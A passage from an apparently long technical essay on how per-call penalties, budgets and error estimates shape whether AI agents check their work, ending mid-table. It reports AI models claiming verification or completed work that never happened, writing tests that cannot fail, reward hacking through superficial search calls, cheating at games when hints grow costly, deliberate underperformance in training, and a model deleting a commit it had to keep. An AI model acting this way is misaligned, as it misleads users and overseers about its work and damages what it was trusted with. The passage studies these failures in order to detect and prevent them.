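| Verification | 7.1 | 2.4 | 34% |

The answers kept 49% of their length, so verification shrank more than the rest of the text. Counting phrases doesn't distinguish useful checks from ones done out of habit, but accuracy held up, which suggests that many of the lost checks were unnecessary on these problems.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) targets later checks directly by penalizing a correct attempt for the share of its tokens that come after the first correct answer. When the model first reaches an answer, it doesn't know whether that answer is correct. Even a perfect check that takes up the last 20% of the text raises the expected reward only if the first answer has more than about a one-in-six chance of being wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 29% less, and its average accuracy fell from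 69.9% to 68.7%. Its accuracy didn't fall on an easier mathematics set, but it fell from 68.5% to 62.4% on AIME 2025.

Models can check their work less even when checking carries no penalty. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before mathematics problems. This shortened one model's reasoning by 12% before its first candidate answer and by 36% after it. They also removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in its context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

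With extra text in its context, one open model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. An agent's context fills up in much the same way during a long task, so a success rate measured on short, separate problems may make late steps look easier than they are.

Shortening the reasoning already in a model's context can have a similar effect. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, rewrote a model's earlier reasoning more concisely and let the model continue. In a coding test, the share of successful runs with long verification just before submission fell from 61.1% to zero. The study included only successful runs, so it doesn't show whether the missing checks would have caught anything.

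Agents check their work more often when given a larger allowance. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 110 coding tasks at different effort settings. The model inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and in 66.8% at the highest setting they compared.

The extra checks don't necessarily go to the tasks that need them. In Sun and colleagues' terminal tests, raising the effort from low to high took Claude Sonnet 5 from 6.6 to 12.3 verification steps on tasks it solved at both levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that strong coding agents use 35–37% of their steps for validation and weak ones 12–19%, almost regardless of the size of the change required, which is a rough measure of difficulty.

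### When the estimate is wrong

*The estimate changes as the model trains.* This is unavoidable when the estimate is the model's own success rate, and offline labels go out of date for the same reason. It could also discourage checking. Suppose running tests raises an agent's success rate on a task from 60% to 95%. Under Xiang and colleagues' formula, the penalty per token then rises by more than half, so the more the tests help, the more the agent is penalized for running them. If it stops running them, its success rate and the penalty both fall again. None of these studies reports such a cycle, so it remains hypothetical. A designer could avoid the problem by measuring difficulty in attempts with the check disabled, much as Chen and colleagues disable tools in some attempts.

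*The task looks easy but hides a trap.* *AdaTIR* provides some direct evidence of this. Its error analysis leaves out problems that both the trained model and its baseline got wrong. On the grade-school set, 32.8% of the baseline's remaining errors and 91.6% of AdaTIR's came from not using a tool. The trade was a good one there because AdaTIR made fewer errors overall, but it would be a bad one if the remaining errors were deletions.

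Folders are a trap of this kind, because they will look easy in any estimate based on success rates. The designer should therefore exempt reads that come before a destructive write from any difficulty-based charge. A larger allowance doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, cleaning up a code repository, the model GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more verification, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that it had to preserve.

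A model might fail on purpose to gain allowance, though this concern is theoretical. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) discusses models that deliberately underperform during reinforcement learning, and argues that a model could work out how to do so if it knew it was in training and tended to reason strategically. The reward gives a model little incentive to do this, because under Xiang and colleagues' penalty, using 10,000 tokens lowers the reward by at most 0.001, while a failed attempt lowers it by 1.

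Measuring difficulty offline makes it easier for a model to gain a larger allowance by failing on purpose, because the attempts that set the difficulty label earn no reward, so the model loses nothing by failing them. A designer can prevent this by setting the allowance from another model's attempts, but the estimate will be less accurate for the model in training.

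## Telling the agent its budget and how likely it is to be wrong

An agent that is given a price only in training learns one set of habits for every task. If its instructions state a budget or the price of each call, a user can change those numbers for each task without retraining the agent. This helps only if the agent acts on the numbers and can tell which calls are worth the price.

### Limits that cancel the reward

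The strictest kind of budget treats overspending as failure. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, define the reward for an attempt as

R = J × 1[total cost of tool calls ≤ B]

where J is a grade from 0 to 1 for the final answer and B is the budget. The second factor is 1 if the agent stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Below the limit, calls are free. With a budget of 50, an agent that spends 49 earns as much as one that spends 5, so it has no reason to skip a check it can afford.

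Close to the limit, the same formula can penalize a check heavily. Suppose the agent in the folder example may make only two calls, and each deletion command has a one-in-ten chance of failing and needing another try. An agent that lists the folder first has one call left for the deletion, so it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that deletes at once has time for a second try, so it finishes within the limit 99% of the time, but it gets one folder in twenty wrong and averages 0.94. With a limit of three calls, listing first averages 0.99 and deleting at once averages 0.95. A hard limit therefore has to leave room for the checks and some failed calls, or the agent will learn to drop the checks.

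Liu, Tian and colleagues tested whether agents using two small models from 2025 keep to such a limit when they know about it. Each of the 765 tasks came with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 units per call.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
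| Prices and spending shown | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Search that abandons plans once they go over budget | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| INTENT, the paper's planner | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Even when it could see prices and its spending, GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget on 32.8% of tasks, often by retrying calls that kept failing. GPT-5 nano, which reasons before it acts, overspent less often, but it solved only 48.5% of the tasks when about 82% were solvable within the budget. The researchers attribute this shortfall to excessive caution about spending.

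INTENT runs alongside the agent without changing its weights. When the agent proposes a call, a second model lists the agent's planned calls by simulating the rest of the attempt as if every call returned what the agent needs. A predictor then estimates each call's chance of success, and INTENT divides the call's price by that chance, because a call that works half the time takes two tries on average. Suppose the agent has 30 units left and plans a search that costs 10 and works half the time, followed by a data request that costs 15 and works three times in four. The listed prices add up to 25, but the expected cost is 20 + 20 = 40. INTENT therefore blocks the search and shows the agent the simulated plan with its estimated chances of success, and the agent proposes something else. A risk setting scales the expected cost up or down before INTENT compares it with the budget.

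The planner is designed on the assumption that the agent has gathered enough information whenever it decides to answer, so it enforces the budget without considering whether the plan includes the checks it needs. An agent whose plan is over budget can make it fit by choosing cheaper tools or by dropping a check. A designer who uses such a planner for tasks with dangerous writes should reserve part of the budget for the checks that come before them.

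### A running count of what is left

A gentler approach is to show the agent its remaining budget and let it decide. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, call their version Budget Tracker. It starts with brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. After each tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining for every tool, with the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of web research questions that take persistent searching:

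| Set-up | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

The paper emphasises that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched an agent with no tracker and a limit of 100, at 31.3% less cost. The comparison at the same limit of 10 is more interesting for somebody who wants agents to check their work. At that limit, the agent with the tracker spent about 31% more than the agent without it and opened nearly twice as many pages. Without the tracker, raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches, because the agent stopped when it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck. Seeing unused calls seems to have encouraged it to keep looking. The instruction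 to make the best use of those calls may explain part of this effect, since the experiment doesn't test the count and the wording separately.

The tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS, that also plans its searches and checks its answers. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the agent then accepts the answer, follows the same lead further or tries another. In a version that stops at the first verified answer, removing this step lowered accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7% to 15.4%. On HLE-Search, whose shorter questions contain fewer details to verify,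 the drop was only from 23.0% to 22.0%. All this checking can use many tokens. In tests by Liu, Tian and colleagues, BATS with GPT-4.1 mini used 4.1 times as many tokens as an agent with no budget information, and with GPT-5 nano it used 5.8 times as many.

### Whether agents know how much they will need

An agent with ten calls left can plan well only if it knows roughly how many it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded attempts by five models with no budget limit. They then replayed each attempt, stopping at each turn to ask the same model how much more it would spend. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering search questions, fixing software bugs and running a simulated warehouse.

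In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. Models that were better at the task did not reliably estimate better. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 71.9% of the software bugs, and its estimated ranges contained the amount it still needed 30.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% and 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

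This optimism is a particular problem for checks because many come at the end of a task. An agent that estimates it needs five more calls but needs nine will have none left for a final check of its work. The harness can prevent this by reserving a few calls only for checking.

Lin and colleagues also tried stopping an attempt when the model predicted that it could not finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points because some of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. Training on examples raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions of whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further reinforcement learning, though, its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. It is therefore easier to get a useful warning that an agent won't finish than a useful estimate of what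 finishing will cost.

### Rationing calls across many tasks

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models $10,000 to spend on web searches across 500 questions about people, products and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. The researchers varied the price of a search. At $20 a model could search for every question, and at $50 for 200 of them. Before each question, the prompt included the price, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made. In one version it also included the number of searches remaining.

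Most of the models searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, kept closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even at prices above $50. Llama3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B hardly responded to the price. When the prompt left out the number of remaining searches, every model failed to control its spending. Calculating that number takes only one subtraction and one division. At $50 a search, a model that has made 120 searches has $4,000 left, enough for 80 more. The harness can do this arithmetic with certainty, so a designer has no reason to leave it to the agent.

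The models were also poor at choosing which questions to search for. Under the tightest budgets, some could occasionally pick the question where searching would help most, but their choices got worse as more searches became available. Stating a cost in the prompt didn't help, and most models gained slightly more from searching when none was stated.

Choosing when to search matters because a search can make an answer less accurate. On questions that GPT-OSS-120B could already answer accurately from memory, forcing it to search lowered its accuracy score 32% of the time. For example, when asked to write a paragraph about "Sky Blue", it accurately described the colour from memory, but after a search it described Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58.

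Wu and colleagues found a better signal by training a small classifier on each model's internal state to predict whether the model would answer badly without help. They then gave the available searches to the questions that the classifier predicted were most likely to be answered badly. With searches allowed on 40% of the questions, this raised the scores of five of the six open models by 0.02 to 0.05 and left the sixth unchanged. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, however, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier found problems where Mistral needed help, but Mistral used the calculator so badly that its answers got worse. The value of a check therefore also depends on how well the agent uses the result.

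### AllocBench

An agent's ability to ration may also depend on what it is rationing. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a model a stream of 60 items of eight types. Three common types make up 85% of the items on average. The model can claim only three types, and each claim earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type. Since the model doesn't know which types are common, a sensible strategy is to claim a type only when it comes up a second time.

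The researchers ran the same streams in four forms. In the simplest, the items are coloured balls. In the second, they are numerical problems that the model can claim with a single call. The third also requires the model to write a program for the type it claims, but nobody tests it. In the fourth, the model must write and run working scripts. The table shows how often a claim went to a type the model was seeing for the first time.

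| Model | Coloured balls | Numerical problems | Program required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

In the task with coloured balls, Opus wrote that it was still gathering information and it was too early to commit. In the task with scripts, it wrote on the first problem that it would create a script for that type of problem, and it mentioned the budget only when the budget had almost run out.

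However, claiming at first sight lost the models very little, given what they knew. If every mix of types is equally likely beforehand, waiting for a second appearance scores 37.0 points on average and claiming at first sight scores 36.7. The gap is wider on the test streams, 43.0 to 34.6, because the researchers built them so that a rare type always appears among the first three items, which the model doesn't know. The stronger evidence is that the same model behaved so differently on identical streams once it had to write code.

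Reinforcement learning on the abstract game reduced an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's first-sight claims on coloured balls from 74% to 6%. The reduction carried over to coins in a chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to numerical problems, where the trained and untrained models were statistically indistinguishable.

These experiments concern investing in reusable scripts, not checking before a risky action, and both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off. They still give designers good reason to test budgeting in the environment where the agent will work, because an agent that answers questions about budgets well may not budget well there. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide whether to spend and another do the work, but they haven't tested this.

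### Why the price is only half of the decision

An agent that stays within its budget still has to decide which checks to spend it on, and for that it needs to know how likely it is to be wrong as well as the price of each check. In the deletion example, the same check at the same price was worth making at a 5% chance of error but not at 0.1%. An agent that knows the price but not the chance of error can only check always, never or at random.

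Calibrate-Then-Act, the method of Ding and colleagues, gives the agent both numbers. It first estimates how likely the agent's assumptions are to be right, then puts the estimates into the prompt next to the prices. The agent can take exploration actions, which return information at a cost, and one commit action, which ends the attempt. The reward for a right answer shrinks with every exploration action. In the file-reading task it is

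R = d_u^U × d_c^C × 1[the answer is right]

where U is the number of unit tests, C is the number of times the agent runs its code, and d_u and d_c are discounts between 0 and 1. A smaller discount means a more expensive action. With d_u = 0.9 and d_c = 0.8, a right answer after two tests and one run earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65. A wrong answer earns 0, however little the agent spent.

The first task, Pandora's Box, is a variant of a puzzle from Martin Weitzman's 1979 paper *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In the original, a searcher faces closed boxes that hold prizes of uncertain value and must pay to open each one. Feng and colleagues summarise the solution, which gives each box a reservation value. This is the sure payment that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it now and opening the box first, with the payment still available. If a box costs 1 to open and has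 an even chance of containing 10 or nothing, its reservation value is 8. A searcher who can already take 8 has an even chance of gaining 2 more by opening the box, which is worth 1 on average, the same as the cost of opening it. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize found is at least as high as the reservation value of every unopened box.

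In Ding and colleagues' version, exactly one box contains a prize of 1, and each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by γ. The agent may also commit to a box without opening it, just as an agent might delete a file without reading it first. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 such puzzles with three boxes. When it wasn't told the probabilities, it followed the optimal strategy in 23% of the puzzles. When it was told them, it did so in 94%, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the 0.649 that perfect play would earn. The model also had to reason before acting. With the probabilities but with reasoning disabled, it played optimally only 20% of the time.

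In one puzzle, the three boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. The reasoning model calculated that committing to the second box was worth 0.68 and that looking inside it first was worth 0.192, so it committed. Without reasoning, the model opened the least likely box and then the most likely one, which reduced its reward to at most 0.04.

The rise from 23% to 94% overstates how much the model's judgement improved. Without the probabilities, a player can't tell which box is best, so even perfect reasoning could not have led to optimal play every time. The result does show that a small model can do the calculation once it has the probabilities.

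*Questions with optional search.* In the second task, the model answers a factual question from memory or retrieves a document first. Retrieving multiplies its reward by γ, so it is worthwhile only if γ times the chance of answering correctly with the document exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory. To estimate the chance from memory, the researchers asked the model how confident it was. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 0.618. The model answered only about 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so most of that gap must have been overconfidence. The researchers then fitted a curve that converts each stated confidence into the accuracy the model achieves at that level, which reduced the error to 0.029.

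A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. A model that put its chance of being right at 23% on every question would have almost no calibration error, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. With average accuracies of 0.226 from memory and 0.578 with a document, such a model should retrieve whenever γ is above 0.39, which would earn about 0.26 over the range of γ in the experiment. Qwen3-8B earned 0.283 using its own judgement and 0.293 with the corrected estimates, so most of the gain from deciding question by question was there before the correction.

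*Reading a file of unknown format.* In the third task, the agent must extract an answer from a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which kind of quotation mark the file uses or whether to skip the first row. The agent can run a unit test, which reveals one of these facts, or guess all three and run its code. File names give hints, and a small predictor trained on them predicted each fact correctly about 67% of the time.

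If the three guesses are independent, all of them are right about 30% of the time. Suppose a test and a run each multiply the reward by 0.8. Running all three tests before the code yields 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Running the code first, and testing only if it fails, yields about 0.47. If a run reduces the reward as much as four tests, testing first is better, yielding 0.21 compared with 0.18 for running the code first. A good agent should therefore decide whether to test first based on how much each action reduces the reward.

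Ordinary training with GRPO raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained agent always ran at least one unit test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the prices. With the predictor's estimates in the prompt during training, the agent tried the code first more often when the price of running it was low, and its average reward was 0.268.

The agent's fixed habit in this task was to check too much, whereas in other experiments a charge led to call collapse. Here both the test and the guess carried a charge, and a wrong guess required an extra run, so the agent could not avoid charges by guessing instead of testing. Trying the code first was also harmless, because a file-reading program that fails leaves the file intact. The attempt can therefore serve as a test, unlike an attempted deletion.

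### Checking the rule for opening a box

The paper's main text gives a simple rule for Pandora's Box, which is to commit to the best box if its probability is above γ and open it otherwise. The first half of the rule is always right, because a plan that opens any box can earn at most γ.

The second half holds for two boxes but fails for three or more. With two, opening one reveals where the prize is, so looking first earns an expected reward of exactly γ, and the agent should look whenever γ exceeds the better box's probability. With three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, each box's probability is 0.333, which is below γ, so an agent that follows the rule opens one. But committing at once earns 0.333, while opening one box and then committing earns 0.4 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 0.267, and opening a second after finding the first empty earns only 0.24. The agent therefore loses at least a fifth of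 its expected reward by looking.

The reason is that one look no longer settles the matter. Call the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, from the highest down. If the agent opens the first box, it finds the prize with probability p₁. If the box is empty, it commits to the second box, and the prize is there with overall probability p₂. A single look is therefore better than committing if

γ(p₁ + p₂) > p₁

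With two boxes, p₁ + p₂ = 1, so this becomes the paper's rule. With three equally likely boxes, γ has to be above one half.

This condition is sufficient to justify a look, but not necessary. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ is 0.65, committing earns 0.5 and a single look earns 0.4875. An agent that will take a second look if the first box is empty earns 0.65 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.536, so this is another case where checks are worthwhile only together.

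The appendix of the paper handles such cases correctly. It defines the value of a set of boxes S as

V(S) = max{ q, γ × (q + (1 − q) × V(S without the best box)) }

where q is the best box's probability among those that remain, and a single remaining box has a value of 1. The proof briefly argues that the agent never needs to open any box except the most likely one. A direct calculation confirms this. Since a full box ends the search, a plan is simply a list of boxes to open until one is full, followed by a box to commit to if they are all empty. A plan with *k* looks earns

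γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᵏpₖ + γᵏpₖ₊₁

and putting the likeliest boxes first gives them the mildest discounts. The agent should work this out for every possible *k*, including no looks at all, and pick the highest.

Ding and colleagues scored the model against the appendix's version, so the 94% figure is still valid. A designer who copied the short rule into an agent's instructions would make the agent check too often. The comparison is simpler if each look subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. One look raises the chance of success from p₁ to p₁ + p₂, so it is worth taking whenever p₂ exceeds that amount.

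### How much a good estimate adds

The gains outside the puzzle were small, about 3.5% on questions and about the same on file reading after training. On file reading, the gain over ordinary training was statistically significant when running the code cost half as much as a test or the same amount. When running the code cost two or four times as much, testing first already worked well, and the two methods did about equally well. The trained agents answered 99.7% of the tasks correctly without the estimates and 99.1% with them, so the benefit came from attempts that cost less.

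The estimates also have to be good. Ding and colleagues replaced the file-name predictor with worse ones and measured the average reward again.

| Estimates in the prompt | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 0.269 |
| Same predictor with 40% of its estimates scrambled | 0.251 |
| Every option equally likely | 0.251 |
| Wrong option at 95% confidence | 0.203 |
| None, ordinary training | 0.259 |

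They describe the method as tolerant of errors because the reward declines gradually. But the agent did worse with scrambled or uninformative estimates than when trained without any, and confidently wrong estimates left it below the untrained model's 0.229. If a designer can't measure how accurate the estimates are, it is safer to leave them out.

In all three tasks, the worst possible outcome is a reward of 0. For an agent that can delete files, the instructions should also state the size of the loss from an error, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of error looks negligible unless the agent has been told that an error loses ten times the reward a success earns.

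The estimate doesn't have to be precise in that case. With those stakes, listing the folder is worth its real cost as long as the chance of error is at least about 1 in 2,250. If one folder in twenty contains a needed file, an estimate a hundred times too low would still barely justify the listing. An estimate of zero would not, and a predictor that has seen only harmless deletions may well produce one. A designer can guard against this by setting a minimum stated chance of error, such as 1 in 1,000, for actions that destroy something.

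## Recognising fake checking and removing the reward for it

An agent that knows the price of a check and its own chance of error can still save effort by faking the check. A fake check is an action that looks like checking but whose result could not or did not affect what the agent did next. The fake is easy to spot if an agent lists a folder, sees the template that a monthly script needs and deletes it anyway. But if the folder contains nothing that is needed, a careful agent and a careless one leave the same record, a listing followed by a deletion. They differ only in what they would have done if the listing had shown a needed file. To tell them apart, a designer has to change the result of the check, or the thing it examines, and see whether the agent acts differently.

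| Form of fake check | What the agent does | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused result | Makes a call and ignores what comes back | Replace the result and see whether the next step changes |
| Test that cannot fail | Runs a test that passes whether or not the work is right | Run the test on work with a known fault |
| Repeat of a settled check | Asks again with no reason to expect a new answer | Compare the result with earlier ones |
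| Report of a check never run | Tells the user that it verified something | Compare the report with the log |

### Documented cases

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepResearcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions from the web. The researchers replaced the text of its tool results with the word "content" and kept the formatting. DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had found the information. They call this tool-call hacking, where the agent earns its reward for a right answer in a valid format but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They describe the pattern as consistent but give no rate.

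OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol includes a test that could not fail. According to the trade news site Forkast, the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. When challenged, the model found that its script assigned the known target value to the result. The value did not come from the integral in the draft, so the script would have given the expected number however wrong the equation was.

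Evidence on repeated checks is less direct. When Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher with more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. They call these searches redundant, but the percentages show how often the agent chose each tool, not how often it repeated a search. Ye and colleagues counted near-copies of earlier calls, which is a better measure of repetition.

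The best-documented form of fake checking is reporting a check that never happened. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) recounts what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model in June 2026. Anthropic used Claude to screen 886 internal work sessions and found 16 in which the model claimed to have finished or verified work when it hadn't. In another 41 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. These are minimum figures, since the screening may have missed some cases.

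In one session, Mythos 5 edited a revenue-reporting workflow and ran four offline checks, including a type check. It then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", although it had never run the workflow. The user ran it and immediately got an error. In another case, the model opened a session to investigate a possible bug in a store of passwords and keys but did nothing in it. Its report still described, as established fact, how one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials.

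A program could catch the second false report by counting the events in the session, since there were none. The first is harder to catch, because the log contains four real checks and somebody has to judge that they don't amount to an end-to-end test. A third case is between these in difficulty. The model described a code change as verified by that night's run, but comparing timestamps would show that it had edited the code after the run.

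### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a fake check that first appeared in GPT-5.1, a ChatGPT model from November 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. For example, a user might ask what a phone plan costs per year, and a model with this habit might send "12 × 35" to the browser and present the answer as if it had looked it up. The multiplication is right, but the monthly price of 35 came from memory and may be out of date.

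OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator". That suggests training rewarded the search call more than what the search found, though none of these publications identifies the part of training responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour among deceptive ones as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so the call may also have let the model avoid citing a source.

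OpenAI found that an audit before release would have exposed the habit. The method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with the previous model, with identifying information automatically removed. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind it finds, researchers write a grading prompt and use it to estimate how often the behaviour will occur after release. They later apply the same prompt to real traffic to check the estimate.

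Williams and colleagues reached this conclusion about GPT-5.1 in retrospect, so it is weaker evidence than a discovery before release. It also rests on one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, although that was the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied. Outsiders could have found it too. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and it showed the behaviour at a similar rate to that in deployment.

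The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a closer estimate. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and suspect that these came mainly from their separate system for generating replies. Fake checking depends on what the tools do, so forecasts of it are particularly likely to be wrong when the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones.

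An error of this size could also cause the audit to miss a new behaviour. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 turns would have contained three or four examples at the forecast rate, compared with about 70 at the real rate. The researchers assume that their audit detects any new behaviour with at least ten examples, so it might have missed this one.

Calculator hacking was rare compared with false reports. In 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about 207 times, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. It claimed to have completed work it hadn't about 259 times. Both categories are broader than fake checking, but they suggest how much of the problem is in what models tell users.

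A simple rule can detect calculator hacking by flagging any search request that contains only arithmetic. But the incentive remains as long as the reward favours attempts that include a search, and the agent can evade the rule by adding a word to the sum or searching for something irrelevant.

### When information costs too much

A high penalty for getting information can also push an agent towards cheating. In a two-week research project, Gerson and Aditya had models play tic-tac-toe against a program that played perfectly, on a six-by-six board with four in a row to win. A model earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could give up a stated number of points for a hint showing the best next move, or it could use its access to the computer to cheat. It first read the game's code and played a practice game, so it could notice ways to cheat and learn that the opponent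 was strong.

The researchers ran each model 20 times at each point deduction for a hint and recorded whether it first took a hint or tried to cheat. As the deduction grew, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated more and took fewer hints. They almost never took a hint when the deduction was 11 points, which would leave even a winning model with −1, the same as a loss. The three models ranked in the same order in a chess version of the experiment, with GPT-5 the most likely to choose hints and Gemini 3 Pro the most likely to cheat. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two open GPT-OSS models, often took hints even when the deduction was 11 points.

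With 20 runs per price, any single result could be off by 20 percentage points or more, so the trend across prices is better evidence than the individual figures. The experiment prompted the models without training them, and training could strengthen the effect because it rewards whatever scores well. The models lost no points for cheating at any price. A model that only maximised its score would never have spent points on a hint, so something else, perhaps a reluctance to cheat, kept these models honest when the price was low. A designer who tests a price only on a small model might miss the problem.

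Penalising each call also encourages fake checks when a designer requires checking. Suppose a deletion earns nothing unless the record shows a check beforehand. A real check takes three calls and raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.995, while a fake one takes one call and leaves the chance unchanged. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the expected reward is 0.965 with the real check and 0.94 with the fake one. With a penalty of 0.05, it is 0.845 with the real check and 0.90 with the fake one, so the requirement only replaces skipped checks with fake ones.

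The real check is no longer worth making once its price exceeds 0.0225. If the reward includes the penalty of 10 for a wrong deletion, that limit rises to about 0.25. A low price for checking and a high penalty for damage therefore discourage fake checks more than requiring a check does.

### How Proof-of-Use rewards evidence

Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to reward an agent for relying on what its tools return, rather than for calling them. Each item in a tool result has its own identifier, whether it comes from a web search, a web page, a local document collection or a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them). After every tool result, the agent must start its reasoning by stating whether the result was helpful and, if so, listing the identifiers of the items it used.

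The citation reward for a step is +1 if this statement has the right form, the verdict matches the list, and every identifier exists in the tool's results. Otherwise it is −1. An attempt's citation score is the average over all steps after the first, or 0 if the agent answers without calling a tool. An honest "no" gets the same reward as a valid citation, which matters because a good check often finds nothing useful.

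A valid identifier shows only that the agent copied it correctly. The second reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. The training program picks a random step with a valid statement and changes the tool result. If the verdict was yes, it replaces the cited items with text about something unrelated. If the verdict was no, it replaces one item with text that looks relevant but may be false. It then measures how probable the model finds the word "yes" before the change (*q*) and after it (*q′*):

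score = q − q′ if the verdict was yes

score = q′ − q if the verdict was no

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the real evidence and 0.2 after the swap. Its score is the difference, 0.7. A model that approves every result would stay at 0.9 and score 0. The test takes little compute because the program only has to recompute the verdict, not rerun the rest of the attempt.

The third reward concerns the answer. A judge model gives a support score from 0 to 1 for how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and a correctness score for agreement with the known answer. Training combines them as

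α × support + (1 − α) × correctness, with α = σ(κ(τ − c))

where *c* is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold, κ sets how abrupt the change is and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. While most answers are wrong, α is high and the agent learns mainly to back up what it says. As it improves, the emphasis moves to being right.

The final reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the attempt has an invalid format. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns the required format by imitating examples written by GPT-5.

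### What the formula encourages

The formula does not penalise calls, and it can reward unnecessary ones. The table below is for a late stage of training, with α at 0.1. It assumes an evidence-swap score of 0.7 for an agent that relies on its evidence and 0 for one that doesn't.

| Attempt | Citation | Evidence swap | Answer | Reward |
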